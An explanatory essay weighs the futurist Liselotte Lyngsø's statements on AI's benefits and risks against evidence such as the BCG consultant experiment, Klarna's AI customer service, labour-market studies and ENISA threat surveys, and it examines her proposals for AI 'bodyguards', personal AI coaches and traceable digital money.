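# Liselotte Lyngsø on the Risks and Benefits of AI

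## Who is Liselotte Lyngsø, and how should her statements about AI be read?

Liselotte Lyngsø (born 1970) is a Danish futurist, someone who studies trends and describes possible futures, usually to help organisations plan. She founded the Copenhagen consultancy Future Navigator and co-hosts the podcast Supertrends. She expects AI to improve work and private life, provided that people prepare for it and decide together what they want it for.

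Lyngsø took an M.Phil. in economics and politics at Oxford. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Liselotte Lyngsø, M.Phil*, her profile as an adviser to the non-profit, which is concerned with threats to humanity, dates the degree to 1995. She then worked in the European Commission's Forward Studies Unit, an in-house office for long-range thinking, became director of research at the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, and joined IKEA's scenario unit in Malmö. Future Navigator's current biography says she founded the company in 2003. An older version, Future Navigator's *Liselotte Lyngsø*, credits her with eight years as research director at the institute. Those eight years are hard to fit between 1995 and 2003 alongside her work for the Commission, IKEA and an ideas agency, unless some of the jobs overlapped or came later. The list of employers is probably sound, but the durations need some caution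 because these biographies are sales material.

Most of her public roles concern transport, ageing and education. She sits on the Danish government's Expert Council on Public Mobility and on the Council for an Age-Friendly Denmark, and on the boards of Copenhagen Business Academy and Folkemødet, the yearly democracy festival on the island of Bornholm. She also co-wrote a study of future cyber threats for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Her career includes no technical work on AI. She is a generalist, and her experience is more relevant to how people and organisations might adopt AI than to how the systems work or how fast they will improve.

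### Forecast and endorsement

The World Economic Forum (2021) defines futures studies as the systematic study of possible, probable and preferable futures. Calling a future possible requires a plausible story, calling it probable requires evidence about trends, and calling it preferable requires values, which trend data cannot supply.

The glossary in the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *Using the future* (2025) reserves "forecasting" for probabilistic statements based on past and present data. A scenario is one of several plausible futures considered side by side. Futurists usually create scenarios by crossing two critical uncertainties in a two-by-two grid and writing a story for each of the four squares. The stories are alternatives, so none of them is a prediction. Backcasting starts with a desired future and works backward to find the steps that would lead there.

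Only a statement about the preferred future should be read as an endorsement. A meteorologist who forecasts an 80 per cent chance of rain is not endorsing rain. Forecasts and endorsements are harder to separate when they come from futurists, because their audience can act on what it hears. If enough shopkeepers believe that customers will soon pay by facial recognition, they will buy the cameras, and the forecast helps to bring about what it predicted. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies makes a similar observation, that organisations now often use foresight to shape developments as well as to prepare for them.

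In a February 2022 podcast interview, written up in *Looking into the Future of Work, Relationships and the Metaverse* (Sylwester, 2022), Lyngsø separated her personal views from her work as a futurist. She said she will tell anyone who asks privately what she thinks, whether as a parent of four or as the head of her firm. As a futurist, though, she tries to stay "apolitical, as neutral as possible". She compared the job to polishing a window so that decision-makers can see more clearly.

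The rule is sensible but hard to apply. Lyngsø classes what she thinks as head of her company as opinion, and her company's website carries much of the English-language record of her views, so a reader there seldom knows in which role she is speaking. The interview itself soon moved from neutrality to advice when, by Sylwester's account, Lyngsø urged people not to be afraid of new technologies.

Her best-known forecast about payment is a good test of this distinction. It appears in Future Navigator's *How a Cashless Society will Enhance the Transition to Sustainable Energy*, an undated post that seems to be from about 2021 and summarises an article from the Danish outlet Erhverv+. The post argues from developments already under way: people were using fingerprints and facial recognition, shops had begun to phase out cash during the pandemic, and the payments company Nets was piloting a scanner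 at Copenhagen Business School that read the blood vessels in a customer's finger. It concludes that biometric payment "will take over". Lyngsø herself says, "Laziness is the way forward." She adds that paying with nothing more than a smile for the camera is "the way to go", and that people will soon forget they ever put a card in a machine and typed a code.

"Will take over" is a prediction, and so is her remark about forgetting the card. "The way to go" would normally be a recommendation. "The way forward" could be either, since it may mean the direction in which things are moving or the one they ought to take. The underlying claim is that people pick whatever takes the least effort, and one could accept it and still dislike where it leads. Lyngsø probably does approve. In a November 2020 article that Future Navigator published under her byline, she listed laziness, along with empathy and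 ethics, among the human skills that machines will not be able to provide, and she seems rather fond of it. Still, the quotation may be a translation from Danish, so one should not infer much from an idiom.

One drawback raised in the same post is that paying could become too easy, and the wait that once made people think twice about a loan could disappear. It is unclear whether this worry is Lyngsø's or the company writer's. But she does consider putting an expiry date on money, so that unspent sums go back to the company or the state, which is a policy idea that most people would see as political.

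Another weakness of the payment-by-smile forecast is that it has no date or probability, so nothing that happens could count against it. The post's forecast about shopping assistants is better because it could be proved wrong. It is that within five years, or by around 2026, a chatbot will start listening in and choosing the right app or loyalty card unprompted.

Lyngsø can present the future neutrally when she sets out to. In "Nature Calls – But what Kind of Nature?", a bylined article on Future Navigator's blog, she describes two versions of 2050. In one, people use technology to restore biodiversity, and nature has legal rights. In the other, they live in megacities, climb Everest in virtual reality and keep a digital twin as a backup of their memories. She doesn't choose between them and ends with questions, including whether we want a better life or a longer one. But the article opens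 by predicting, without qualification, that there will be cheap laboratory-grown meat by 2050 and that within thirty years "we won't need nature as we know it". She treats the technology as settled and leaves open only what people do with it. She did the same in a panel discussion on automation, also reported on the blog, where she called technology neutral and said that using it right is "our job". The two scenarios are therefore of little help to a reader who doubts that the technology will arrive on schedule or that it is neutral.

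Her former institute, the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, takes a stricter view, stating in *Foresight* that foresight is "not about predicting the future". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Futures Studies* distinguishes "pop futurists", who predict with confidence, from practitioners who explore alternatives. Future Navigator's front page, which has a 2023 copyright line, reads "We can predict the future". It then describes the firm as the world's largest company, for which everybody works without knowing it, so the slogan is at least half a joke. Lyngsø both makes confident predictions and explores alternatives, sometimes in the same article.

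### What each kind of source can prove

The strongest evidence of what Lyngsø thinks is what she has said or written in her own name. A quotation in a dated interview shows that she held a view at that time, in roughly those words, but not that the view is correct. The 2020 article under her byline quotes "Liselotte Lyngsø" in the third person, which suggests that a colleague helped write it. Future Navigator also republished the February 2022 interview as *The Future of Work, Relationships and the Metaverse*, so the two versions count as one source for the neutrality statement.

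A bigger difficulty is that the 2020 article and the 2022 interview both came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of what Lyngsø has said about AI since then is available in English only as paraphrase, in posts such as Future Navigator's *The Future of Work with AI* of February 2025, so attribution tends to be weaker for the period when the subject is more interesting.

The IT company TCS consulted Lyngsø and other experts for *Working Towards the Future*, a survey report on AI in working life. Her answers have some value as evidence because an outside body set the topic and published the result. But Future Navigator's summary mixes her contribution with the survey's figures. For example, it was the survey's respondents, 90 per cent of them, who viewed generative AI positively, which is not evidence that she does. The summary does credit her with the forecast that journalism,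 marketing, sales and teaching will gain from AI. It also describes AI "bodyguards" that would warn and encourage their users, an idea that recurs in her keynote advertising.

Other people's reports of her talks can establish the topics and the gist, but rarely the wording. The most useful is Keith Amoss's account of her talk to the British Chamber of Commerce for Luxembourg on 19 October 2022, published by the Luxembourg news outlet Delano (2022). Amoss belonged to one of the chamber's own groups, so he wrote as a friendly host. He reports Lyngsø saying that technology must be democratised, so that people decide collectively what they want and are not led into a dystopian world. He also reports her advising leaders to take a "neutral, apolitical" stance. A different listener had recorded the same words in the February interview, eight months earlier, so the phrase is probably a settled part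 of how she talks. In February, though, she was describing her own professional restraint, while in October she was advising the people who have to make the choices.

Future Navigator published its own post about that evening, which allows a rare check of the company's writing against Amoss's account. Both mention deepfakes, scams, fake news and hugging through avatars. Only Amoss's account includes the call to democratise technology and the word "dystopian". In the company's version, she "got people excited about the future", and the political point is reduced to a line about considering what kind of society we want. This is a reason to suspect that the company's other posts understate her reservations, though one comparison cannot settle how they were written.

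These third-person posts are the most plentiful source, but they are awkward to use because they mix quotation, summary of a magazine article and the company's own enthusiasm, often without marking which is which. Future Navigator's *The Future is Now*, about a talk she gave at the Datacenter Forum in 2024, promises to explain "why we should all be excited" about AI. She founded the firm, so it is fair to assume that she does not object to what it publishes about her, but that does not justify attributing a particular sentence to her unless the post does.

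When Lyngsø calls a technology exciting, she may be postponing judgement rather than expressing approval. The Datacenter post describes how she discovered that her son had secretly spent 4,000 euros on PlayStation games over three years. According to Future Navigator, she responded with "Interesting. Exciting!", a phrase she uses at such moments to stay calm and curious. She then rented out his room to cover the cost. Amoss had heard much the same thing in Luxembourg, where Lyngsø called it ideal to see new developments as "both interesting and exciting".

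Keynote advertisements are the weakest evidence of Lyngsø's views on AI. The blurb for her AI lecture on Future Navigator's site reads "You can win, but you can also lose. Everything", and then promises "a fun and inspiring future". The same text appears in *Liselotte Lyngsø*, a speaker profile hosted by fellow futurist Gerd Leonhard, but the repetition adds no further evidence. An advertisement shows what she offers to talk about and how she thinks she can attract an audience, so "everything" should not be read as an estimate of risk.

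Lyngsø sells keynotes, workshops and courses in spotting trends, and the company's posts regularly end with an invitation to her masterclass. Her message that AI will benefit people who prepare and harm those who don't is also a reason to buy the course. The message could still be true, and someone who sincerely believed it might well start such a business. But both her optimism and her alarm can help sell her services, so a warning from her does not necessarily go against her own interest. Her specific, checkable claims deserve more attention than her general urgency. One testimonial in the Gerd Leonhard profile suggests that she keeps to her rule with paying clients. After a workshop at the insurer Liberty, an organiser passed on a manager's question about what Lyngsø herself saw as the biggest game changer, and added that she knew Lyngsø preferred the audience to decide.

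*Supertrends* should be the best source, because Lyngsø speaks there at length, in Danish, and in her own words rather than a copywriter's. PodcastAI's *Supertrends* lists two episodes from June 2025 that are directly about AI. The first, "Fra AI til ÆI – Dyrk ægte intelligens" ("From AI to ÆI – cultivate genuine intelligence", a pun on the Danish word for genuine), came out on 12 June and lasts 62 minutes. The second, a half-hour live recording from Folkemødet, came out on 17 June. It is about teaching with AI towards 2050, and its title is a question about whether this is cheating. Neither title is evidence of her opinion, since the first episode could criticise AI or promote it, and she could give any answer to the question about cheating.

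Podcasts with several speakers also make it easy to credit one host with another's views. The Mindblowers Podcast has an English-language episode on China with Lyngsø, the futurist Daniel Käfer and the investor Lars Tvede, and its chapter list includes "China grows while EU regulate" without naming a speaker. Tvede is also her co-host on Supertrends, but the confidence about AI that he expressed to Momme (2026), in *»AI vil frigøre mennesket.« Lars Tvede tror, at fremtiden bliver fantastisk*, is his own.

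## What good does she expect from AI, and does the evidence bear it out?

Lyngsø mainly hopes that AI will give people more time for one another. She expects it to take over routine work, and the people who did that work to spend the freed time on human contact. She calls the result re-humanization. That argument is specific enough to check, but she also uses the word more loosely. Future Navigator quotes her telling a 2022 meeting of the business magazine Fast Company that data can "re-humanize both humans and the planet".

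Her best example comes from her talk at the Datacenter Forum in 2024. According to Future Navigator's summary, social workers in Denmark let AI handle the administration so that they can concentrate on listening to people and caring for them. The company then asks readers to imagine a social worker talking with a child about life at home, while an AI bot in the background makes sure that the right questions come up. Here the bot does much more than paperwork, because it has a part in the conversation. Future Navigator names no municipality and gives no figure for hours saved, so the example illustrates Lyngsø's idea but doesn't show how well it works.

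The last step in this chain is the most likely to fail, because the employer decides what happens to the time that AI saves. Suppose a social worker has 20 families and a 40-hour week, half of it spent with the families and half on paperwork, so each family gets an hour. If AI halves the paperwork, each could get an hour and a half. But if the municipality then gives her 27 families, each gets roughly an hour again. The same happens if it cuts staff and the remaining social workers take over the families of those who left. Taking on more families may be a good use of the time, especially if there is a waiting list, but it isn't re-humanization, because no family gets more attention.

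In another of her examples, AI takes over the human contact. A sales bot called Elsie starts conversations with potential clients on LinkedIn, chats about conferences they have attended and books meetings for a human salesperson, who wakes up to an interested client. Lyngsø presents both cases as good news, but the social worker uses AI for the forms and keeps the relationship, while the salesperson lets AI start it.

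### A coach in the pocket

Lyngsø expects much of AI's benefit to come from a personal AI, an assistant that knows one person's habits and data and advises them or acts on their behalf. She calls it a coach, a butler or a co-worker, depending on the audience. At work it would listen to how its user does things, look for patterns and suggest better routines.

In her answer to *Working Towards the Future*, a 2024 survey by Tata Consultancy Services, Lyngsø wrote, "You will always have a coach/co-worker in your pocket", which could be a replica of your boss or someone else who can help you. She also expected flatter groups and "AI thought reading" that improves teamwork. She doesn't explain thought reading in her published answer. If she means software that guesses what people are thinking from their words, that would be a modest extension of what exists, but reading brain signals across a whole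 team would be a much bolder forecast.

The replica of the boss seems at odds with the flatter groups. An employee who carries a copy of the boss around all day might feel coached or feel watched, depending largely on who controls the assistant. The loss of privacy is a separate problem. Sixty per cent of respondents expected companies to provide the AI, and 40 per cent expected employees to bring their own.

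TCS's in-house futurists ran the survey. They name 15 respondents, including Lyngsø, and say others chose to remain anonymous, but they don't give a total. Nearly half of the 90 per cent who were optimistic were very optimistic. TCS sells AI consulting, and its staff used generative AI to help analyse the answers and draft the text. Neither fact makes the numbers wrong, but the respondents were not a random sample. If there were 20 of them, each would account for five percentage points.

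Even a large random sample of futurists could show only what futurists expect. Checking whether their optimism tends to be right would mean scoring their past forecasts, which TCS didn't do. We also can't learn much about jobs from the 90 per cent figure. Gayemarie Brown, a consultant who took part, expected AI to "replace most entry level jobs", and the futurist Jamais Cascio thought it could probably take over most of them. TCS stressed that such jobs would change but not necessarily disappear.

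Lyngsø's forecast of an AI butler is easier to check because it has a date. Around New Year 2025, she gave the magazine Woman ten trends for that year. One, in Future Navigator's retelling, was "Everyone gets a butler", meaning that AI would study people's routines, save them time and help them balance work, family and leisure. Another was that AI would move from dialogue to action.

The move from dialogue to action began on time. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and carry out tasks for its user, on plans including one at $20 a month. It asked for permission before consequential steps such as purchases. By December 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, the same price bought newer personal agents from OpenAI that could browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. A $20 subscription is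 still some way from a butler for everyone. Lyngsø's butler was also supposed to help people decide how much of the week to give their children, which is harder to leave to an agent than ordering groceries.

### The precision society

Lyngsø expects the agricultural, industrial and information societies to be followed by a "precision society", in which companies and public services use data to fit what they offer to each person. A cleaning firm would clean only what needs it, when it needs it. Managers would know when each employee works best, with whom, at what room temperature and in what health, and would arrange the job accordingly. Her formula for fairness is to treat everyone the same by treating them differently, and she thinks young employees will come to demand it. In health care, AI would combine readings from wearable devices with genetic and lifestyle data, predict each person's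 risks and suggest how to prevent illness.

Future Navigator's post on cashless payment gives the most vivid example. When a man wants to spend 500,000 kroner on a new knee, a "well-being account" uses data from other people's lives to predict that the knee won't make him happy. It recommends going to the gym three times a week, seeing more of his wife and getting a dog. In the same post, a digital twin (a data-based model of a person that can simulate the results of their choices) advises someone who wants to work from home four days a week to spend at least three at the office, for the company of other people. According to the post, Lyngsø justifies this by saying that people can't see for themselves what is good for them in the short and long term.

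Even if data from other people's lives show that dog owners who exercise are happier than people with new knees, a dog might not make this man happier. People in pain may be less likely to get a dog, and he may need the new knee to walk it. Advice for one person requires evidence about what would change if that person acted differently, which is much harder to get than a large amount of data. None of Lyngsø's examples comes with a trial comparing tailored advice with ordinary advice, so the precision she expects is still unproven in these cases.

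She does see a danger in too much tailoring. In an article for FORA Magazine she described a "feedback crisis" in which people who search online find only what they already knew to look for, and other people have stopped telling them the rest. A personal AI that tells its user what he wants to hear would make this worse. She expects successful workplaces to counter this by becoming a kind of "feedback fitness center", where a community makes up for what individual tailoring leaves out. This is probably the most thoughtful part of her case, because she concedes that human contact takes some organising even when people have free time.

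### The figures in the 2024 talk

Future Navigator writes that Lyngsø also said in her Datacenter Forum talk that AI makes young workers 43 per cent more efficient and experienced employees 17 per cent. The post gives no source, but the figures almost certainly come from a well-known experiment that *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) describes, since both match its results.

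The experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks in developing a new product. With AI, those who had scored below average on the baseline task improved on their own scores by 43 per cent, and those above average by 17 per cent.

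So the researchers compared weaker and stronger performers, not young and experienced ones, and the percentages refer to scores for the work, not to efficiency. Consultants with AI also finished tasks about 25 per cent faster, but that is a separate result. It is unclear whether Lyngsø or the company's writer made the mistake. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises the version published in a journal in March 2026, which gives smaller gains of 31 per cent for the bottom half and 11 per cent for the top half. Lyngsø couldn't have known that in 2024, but anyone who repeats her figures now should know about the newer ones.

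The underlying idea has some support. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that productivity gains are common, especially for lower performers. Many beginners are lower performers at first. The review also finds mixed effects on inequality.

Future Navigator's account of the talk leaves out the half of the experiment in which consultants did worse with AI. These consultants worked on a business case in which GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed a clue in the interview notes. Without AI, 84.5 per cent got the right answer, compared with 70.6 per cent with GPT-4 and 60 per cent with GPT-4 plus the introduction to prompting. The researchers chose the case because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities, and GPT-4 is long out of date, so a current model might well solve it. But people often can't tell which tasks a model will get wrong, a harder problem that better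 models don't automatically solve.

Lyngsø also told the audience about a Danish labour union where, according to one union representative, job training that once took two and a half years now takes four to five months, a cut of more than 80 per cent. She added that young lawyers are becoming billable in record time. Even if both stories are true, they do not show how much the trainees have learned. In some of the experiments in the 2025 review, many users pasted in the AI's answers, which suggests that they had outsourced the task rather than become better at it. Similarly, a trainee who produces acceptable work after five months because AI drafts it may know less than earlier trainees did after two and a half years.

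### What happened at Klarna

The talk's example of the Swedish payments company Klarna is a better test of the chain, because one can follow what happened next. Lyngsø said Klarna's AI customer service was solving problems in many languages, bringing in millions in profit and freeing staff for trickier, more human tasks.

Klarna's own management described the effects differently. Fortune (2024) reported in December the company's claim that its assistant did the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the total wage bill was shrinking and that he had won over employees by promising that part of the gains would go into their pay. According to Gizmodo, he also boasted of cutting the headcount from 3,800 to 2,000 through what he called natural attrition. Lyngsø's argument is weak at this step, because much of the time AI saved went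 into having fewer employees.

Klarna partly changed course in May 2025, when Siemiatkowski announced a recruitment drive so that customers could always reach a human, as PYMNTS reported in *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. The company was testing an "Uber-type" arrangement in which agents log in and work remotely. He admitted that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality".

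Klarna kept using its AI assistant after it began recruiting people again, and Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy* notes that the company still expected its workforce to shrink. According to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*, Klarna said by early 2026 that the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, and it planned to use people for VIP service while AI answered the easy questions. Lyngsø was right that people would get the more human tasks, but there are fewer of these workers, and Siemiatkowski's stated reasons for recruiting again were quality and the brand, not the time that AI had freed.

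### Denmark and the jobs of the young

Lyngsø would like Denmark to become the next global AI hub. According to Future Navigator, this is because she thinks the Nordic region brings a fresh perspective and could lead in making AI sustainable. The company adds that Denmark could be at the forefront of "greener, more ethical AI solutions". This is more a hope than a forecast, since it has no date and no measure of "greener" or "more ethical". "Hub" could also mean a place that develops AI, houses the servers or uses AI a lot.

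Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, find that most Danish employers in occupations exposed to AI have introduced chatbot initiatives, and that workers report productivity benefits. For the first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they used surveys from late 2023 and 2024 that covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations. They linked the answers to official records and compared changes in pay and hours between workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots and those that didn't. They found no effect on pay or hours. The latest version is precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's launch, and the result also holds for early-career jobs.

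American data give young people more cause for concern. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less-exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. In the November 2025 version, they put the decline at 16 per cent and found it mainly in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting workers. They allowed for shocks to individual firms, but this comparison can't rule out every other cause.

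The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Danish estimates end about two years after ChatGPT appeared. The American ones cover another year and a half, during which AI improved a great deal and the gap widened. The two countries' labour markets also differ.

Neither study refutes Lyngsø's claim that young workers become more productive, because productivity can rise while employment falls. AI can make a junior lawyer much better at her job and also lead the firm to hire three juniors where it used to hire five. Lyngsø's talk, as the company reports it, covers the boost to the three who are hired but not the loss of the other two jobs.

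The Danish study also suggests where the saved time goes. Recorded hours haven't fallen, so people aren't going home earlier. According to a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, employers seem to be adapting to AI mainly by reorganising tasks, and the new duties include producing content, overseeing AI and integrating it with other systems. Some AI users have moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to shift average earnings. Workers could still be spending more time with clients or children without working longer hours. Testing this would require recording how long Danish social workers spend with each family, and how many families they have, before and after they start using AI.

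## Which dangers does she name, and what does she want done about them?

Lyngsø says less about AI's dangers than about its benefits, and most of her warnings that can be dated come from 2022. In the February interview that Sylwester wrote up, she said that AI "repeats the patterns that we already have in society", so a biased society will "get more of the same".

Suppose a bank has for years turned down applicants from one suburb more often than equally well-off applicants from elsewhere. A model trained on the bank's files will give applicants with that suburb's postcode lower scores, although nobody programmed it to. The new refusals then go into the files, and the next model is trained on them too.

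"More of the same" may understate the problem. A prejudiced loan officer affects one branch, but if many banks buy the same biased model, an applicant can't simply try the next bank. But a model is easier to check than a loan officer, because one can run the same application through it twice, changing only the postcode.

Her warning is also hard to reconcile with her remark on the automation panel that technology is neutral and that our job is to use it right. A well-meaning loan officer will still get biased advice from a model trained on those files, so somebody has to build the model right or test it first. Lyngsø comes close to this point in her 2020 article on Future Navigator's blog about future jobs. She expects algorithms to take over accountants' sums while the accountants make sure that the data is "ethical, valid and understandable", but she doesn't explain how they would recognise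 unethical data.

She warned about deepfakes in the Luxembourg talk in October 2022. According to Delano, she described lifelike recordings that use the faces and voices of famous people, and said that they could lead to more scams and fake news. A scam works if it fools one person for long enough to make a payment, but fake news has to fool many people or at least leave them unsure what to believe. Once everyone knows that video can be faked, a politician can also dismiss a genuine recording. The warning has held up, since ENISA's *Cyber Threats*, an overview from the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists AI-enabled disinformation and deepfakes among current trends.

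Deepfakes are also a problem for her forecast that people will pay by smiling at a camera. A face that others can copy makes a poor password because its owner can't change it. Payment companies can add further checks, such as whether a live person is at the camera, but they then have to keep improving those checks as forgers get better.

The "feedback crisis" that Lyngsø described in FORA Magazine is a slower kind of harm. In its undated summary of the article, Future Navigator says that communities require trust and often involve conflict, so some people will find it easiest to avoid them, especially now that technology can tell us exactly what we want to hear. The point about technology is the company's and not a quotation from her, but it fits her argument. She thinks people need communities where they can debate climate, biodiversity and new technologies, and decide "what we want and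 what we don't". If she is right, technology can weaken the discussions in which people would decide what to do about it.

### What does "everything" mean?

Her most dramatic warning is the line in her current keynote advertisement that people can lose "everything". Future Navigator doesn't spell out what that includes, but it sounds like losing customers, staff or a career rather than human extinction. The next sentence is about being prepared and curious, and curiosity is not an obvious defence against extinction. The advertisement for her other popular keynote also warns companies that they could be "left empty-handed" if they don't embrace new feedback methods and treat employees as individuals.

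In the automation panel, Lyngsø gave a more useful account of how people might lose out. She doesn't expect a jobless future, because she thinks human wants grow faster than machines can satisfy them. In her view, better AI and domestic robots would create more demand for care, training and health care. But Future Navigator concedes in its summary that people might lose their old jobs before the new ones exist. Her answer is "just in time" education, which teaches people skills throughout life as they need them, instead of teaching them everything in their first twenty-odd years. The summary leaves out who would pay for the courses, and what a 50-year-old bookkeeper would live on while taking them. Just-in-time education also requires someone to know which skills the new jobs will need, which is hardest to know before those jobs exist.

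Preparation would do little about another division she described in 2022, between "time owners", who choose when and where they work, and "time slaves", such as health-care workers who have to be in a hospital at a given hour. She thought this division could become sharper than the one between the vaccinated and the unvaccinated. A nurse has to turn up for the night shift however curious she is, so she would need better pay, more say over the rota or a different job.

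### A bodyguard made of AI

The most distinctive protection Lyngsø proposes against these dangers is more AI. Future Navigator's post on the TCS survey describes AI "bodyguards" that would offer real-time security and advice, as well as warnings and encouragement. Neither the post nor the keynote advertisement explains how they would work.

If a woman got a call from someone who sounded like her grandson asking for money, her bodyguard software would have to listen to the call, look for signs of a synthetic voice, check the number, notice that she is opening her banking app, and interrupt. This could be valuable because she may be unable to hear that the voice is fake, and she may panic if she thinks her grandson is in trouble. Many people already let a spam filter scan their email for similar reasons.

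But the bodyguard needs access to her calls, contacts and bank account, and that access could be misused. It will also make mistakes. Suppose one call in 1,000 is a scam and the bodyguard correctly judges 99 per cent of both scams and genuine calls. Out of 1,000 calls, it will probably catch the scam, but it will also raise about ten false alarms. If ten warnings out of eleven are wrong, she may well start to ignore them. If the bodyguard improves and the false alarms stop, she may rely on it completely and stop checking for herself.

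In *Foresight Cybersecurity Threats for 2030*, Mattioli and Malatras (2024) report that cybersecurity experts whom ENISA consulted in autumn 2023 raised related worries about the public's over-reliance on AI and the blind spots of probabilistic threat detection. Tampering with deepfake detection software before it reaches users came only 15th among the 21 threats they scored. It would matter more in a world of AI bodyguards, since an attacker who corrupted one popular product could reach every user who had stopped checking for themselves.

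How well the bodyguard protects its user may also depend on who supplies it. One supplied by an employer may protect the employer's secrets better than the employee's. A company that sells the bodyguard by subscription will want customers to like it, so it may encourage them more reliably than it warns them. The grandmother could more simply hang up and call her grandson on the number she already has, and a bodyguard that taught her to do this would leave her less dependent on it.

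### Money that keeps a record

The fullest treatment of surveillance under Lyngsø's name is the post on cashless money, which Future Navigator based on an Erhverv+ article. Unlike cash, digital money can leave an automatic record of who paid whom for every purchase. It can also carry conditions, so that a payment goes through only if it is for something approved. The post covers both possibilities and calls much of this "nudging".

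The promised benefits are that organised crime would become harder and the black economy might disappear completely. Russia is supposed to gain 35 per cent in tax revenue from monitoring cash flows in real time, but the company gives no source for this figure. Real-time records would presumably make it harder to hide income, but criminals adapt, so "completely" is too strong. ENISA's experts put an increase in cybercrime that uses digital currencies 13th on their list, but that category probably has more to do with cryptocurrencies than with money a state can trace, so it doesn't refute the claim.

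The environmental argument for traceable money is that it could steer people towards better choices. By the company's account, Lyngsø has "no doubt" that technology and nudging will speed up the move to sustainable energy. The post's examples include firms that offer their employees electric cars, and a discussion in Sweden about earmarking parental-leave money so that parents can't spend it on cigarettes or alcohol. Offering an electric car is a nudge because employees can refuse it, whereas earmarking restricts what parents can buy with the money.

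Earmarking also requires much closer surveillance than ordinary card payments do. When a parent pays 400 kroner at a supermarket, the bank normally needs only the total and the name of the shop. To allow nappies but block wine, the system has to know what is in the basket. The same would apply to a bonus that employees could spend only on green purchases. Even if nobody at the firm meant to pry, somebody would hold a list of what each employee tried to buy, which can reveal a pregnancy, an illness or a drinking problem.

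It is hard to tell how much of this Lyngsø supports. Apart from the line about laziness, her only separately marked quotation is about personal finance. She says people will be able to "fast-forward" their finances and see what a purchase would mean for their well-being. The company paraphrases her on nudging and on money with an expiry date. It makes the claims about crime and Russia, and gives the Swedish example, in its own voice.

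The passage on China is the most troubling part. It describes the digital yuan, the central bank's currency, as traceable and free of transaction fees. It reports that the authorities cut the electricity in certain residential areas between 10 pm and 5 am because people were staying up to play games or watch films. Employees reportedly came to work "happy and profitable" afterwards. The passage also mentions that children may play online games for only one hour a day, three days a week. The company calls these "pretty wild investment decisions on behalf of the citizens", but adds that in return the Chinese get advanced technologies that benefit them "tremendously".

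Future Navigator cites no evidence that the employees were happier and doesn't say who asked them. Even if they were happier, someone who sleeps because the state has turned off the lights hasn't made a wiser choice. Lyngsø may have said something similar to Erhverv+, or the company's writer may have added the praise, so it can't count as her opinion.

Near the end, the company asks how much the state should interfere in how people spend their money. Lyngsø replies that she welcomes private individuals' growing interest in investing. She thinks ordinary Danes should form opinions about their investments and not leave them to "random pension companies".

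This doesn't answer the objection because, although someone who chooses her own shares has more control over her savings, the state or her employer can see her purchases as easily as before. On the most charitable reading, Lyngsø wants people to take charge of their money generally and thinks those who do will also defend their privacy. Or she may have given Erhverv+ a better answer that the summary left out. A direct reply would cover who may see the records, how long they may keep them, and whether people can still use cash.

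The post suggests that people might not mind because they are generous with their data when it could improve their health, and they like fast, convenient payments. That is true of many people, but it works as a defence only while they can choose otherwise, and the post expects shops to phase out cash. It then moves on to parked cars and wasted fertiliser, and closes with Lyngsø's prediction that people will look back on 2021 and wonder how they could have been so naive as to think they could work everything out for themselves. This makes the missing answer more important, because it matters more who decides for people when they make fewer decisions themselves.

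### Her connection with ENISA

Lyngsø's Future Navigator profile credits her with co-authoring "Cyber Threat 2030" for ENISA. This is presumably the agency's study of cybersecurity threats for 2030, but the 2023 report, by Mattioli, Malatras and colleagues, doesn't list her as an author. Its six authors, two from ENISA and four from the consultancy Detecon, thank an expert working group on foresight that advised on methods and scenarios and reviewed drafts. ENISA's 2021 *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* sought people with skills in futures studies, so Lyngsø would have been a natural candidate. But the acknowledgements don't name the group's members, and no public list has been found to confirm whether she was one. If she was, "contributor" would be a safer description than "co-author".

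The 2023 report ranked "digital surveillance authoritarianism" and loss of privacy third among the threats, and abuse of AI tenth. In the 2024 update they came fifth and ninth. For the update, Mattioli and Malatras used a Delphi survey, in which experts give their estimates, see the group's answers and comments, and can then revise their own. ENISA invited 33 experts, of whom 24 took part and 13 completed the whole survey. The ranking is based on each threat's average impact score multiplied by its average likelihood score, which gave surveillance 15.34 and abuse of AI 13.22.

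Surveillance fell in the ranking mainly because the experts now thought it less likely, while they thought abuse of AI more likely. There were so few experts that a couple of them changing their minds could move a threat up or down a place. The answers are also from 2023, and AI has improved so much since then that the experts might no longer rank AI-enhanced cyberattacks 16th. The ranking doesn't reveal Lyngsø's own opinion, because even if she took part, the published averages don't show her scores.

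### Curiosity, ethics and public debate

Curiosity is the remedy Lyngsø recommends most often. In her keynote she invites people to train their "curiosity muscle", and she gave the leaders in Luxembourg similar advice. People who try out new tools will probably understand them better than those who avoid them. But being curious doesn't help people judge when to stop, and scammers also use curiosity to get people to click on links.

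Lyngsø also calls for "a strong ethical compass" in the keynote but doesn't specify which values should guide it. One parent might approve of earmarked benefits because they protect children's health, while another might reject them because they let the state see what she buys. Both have an ethical compass, but they need a way to weigh health against privacy, which Lyngsø doesn't propose.

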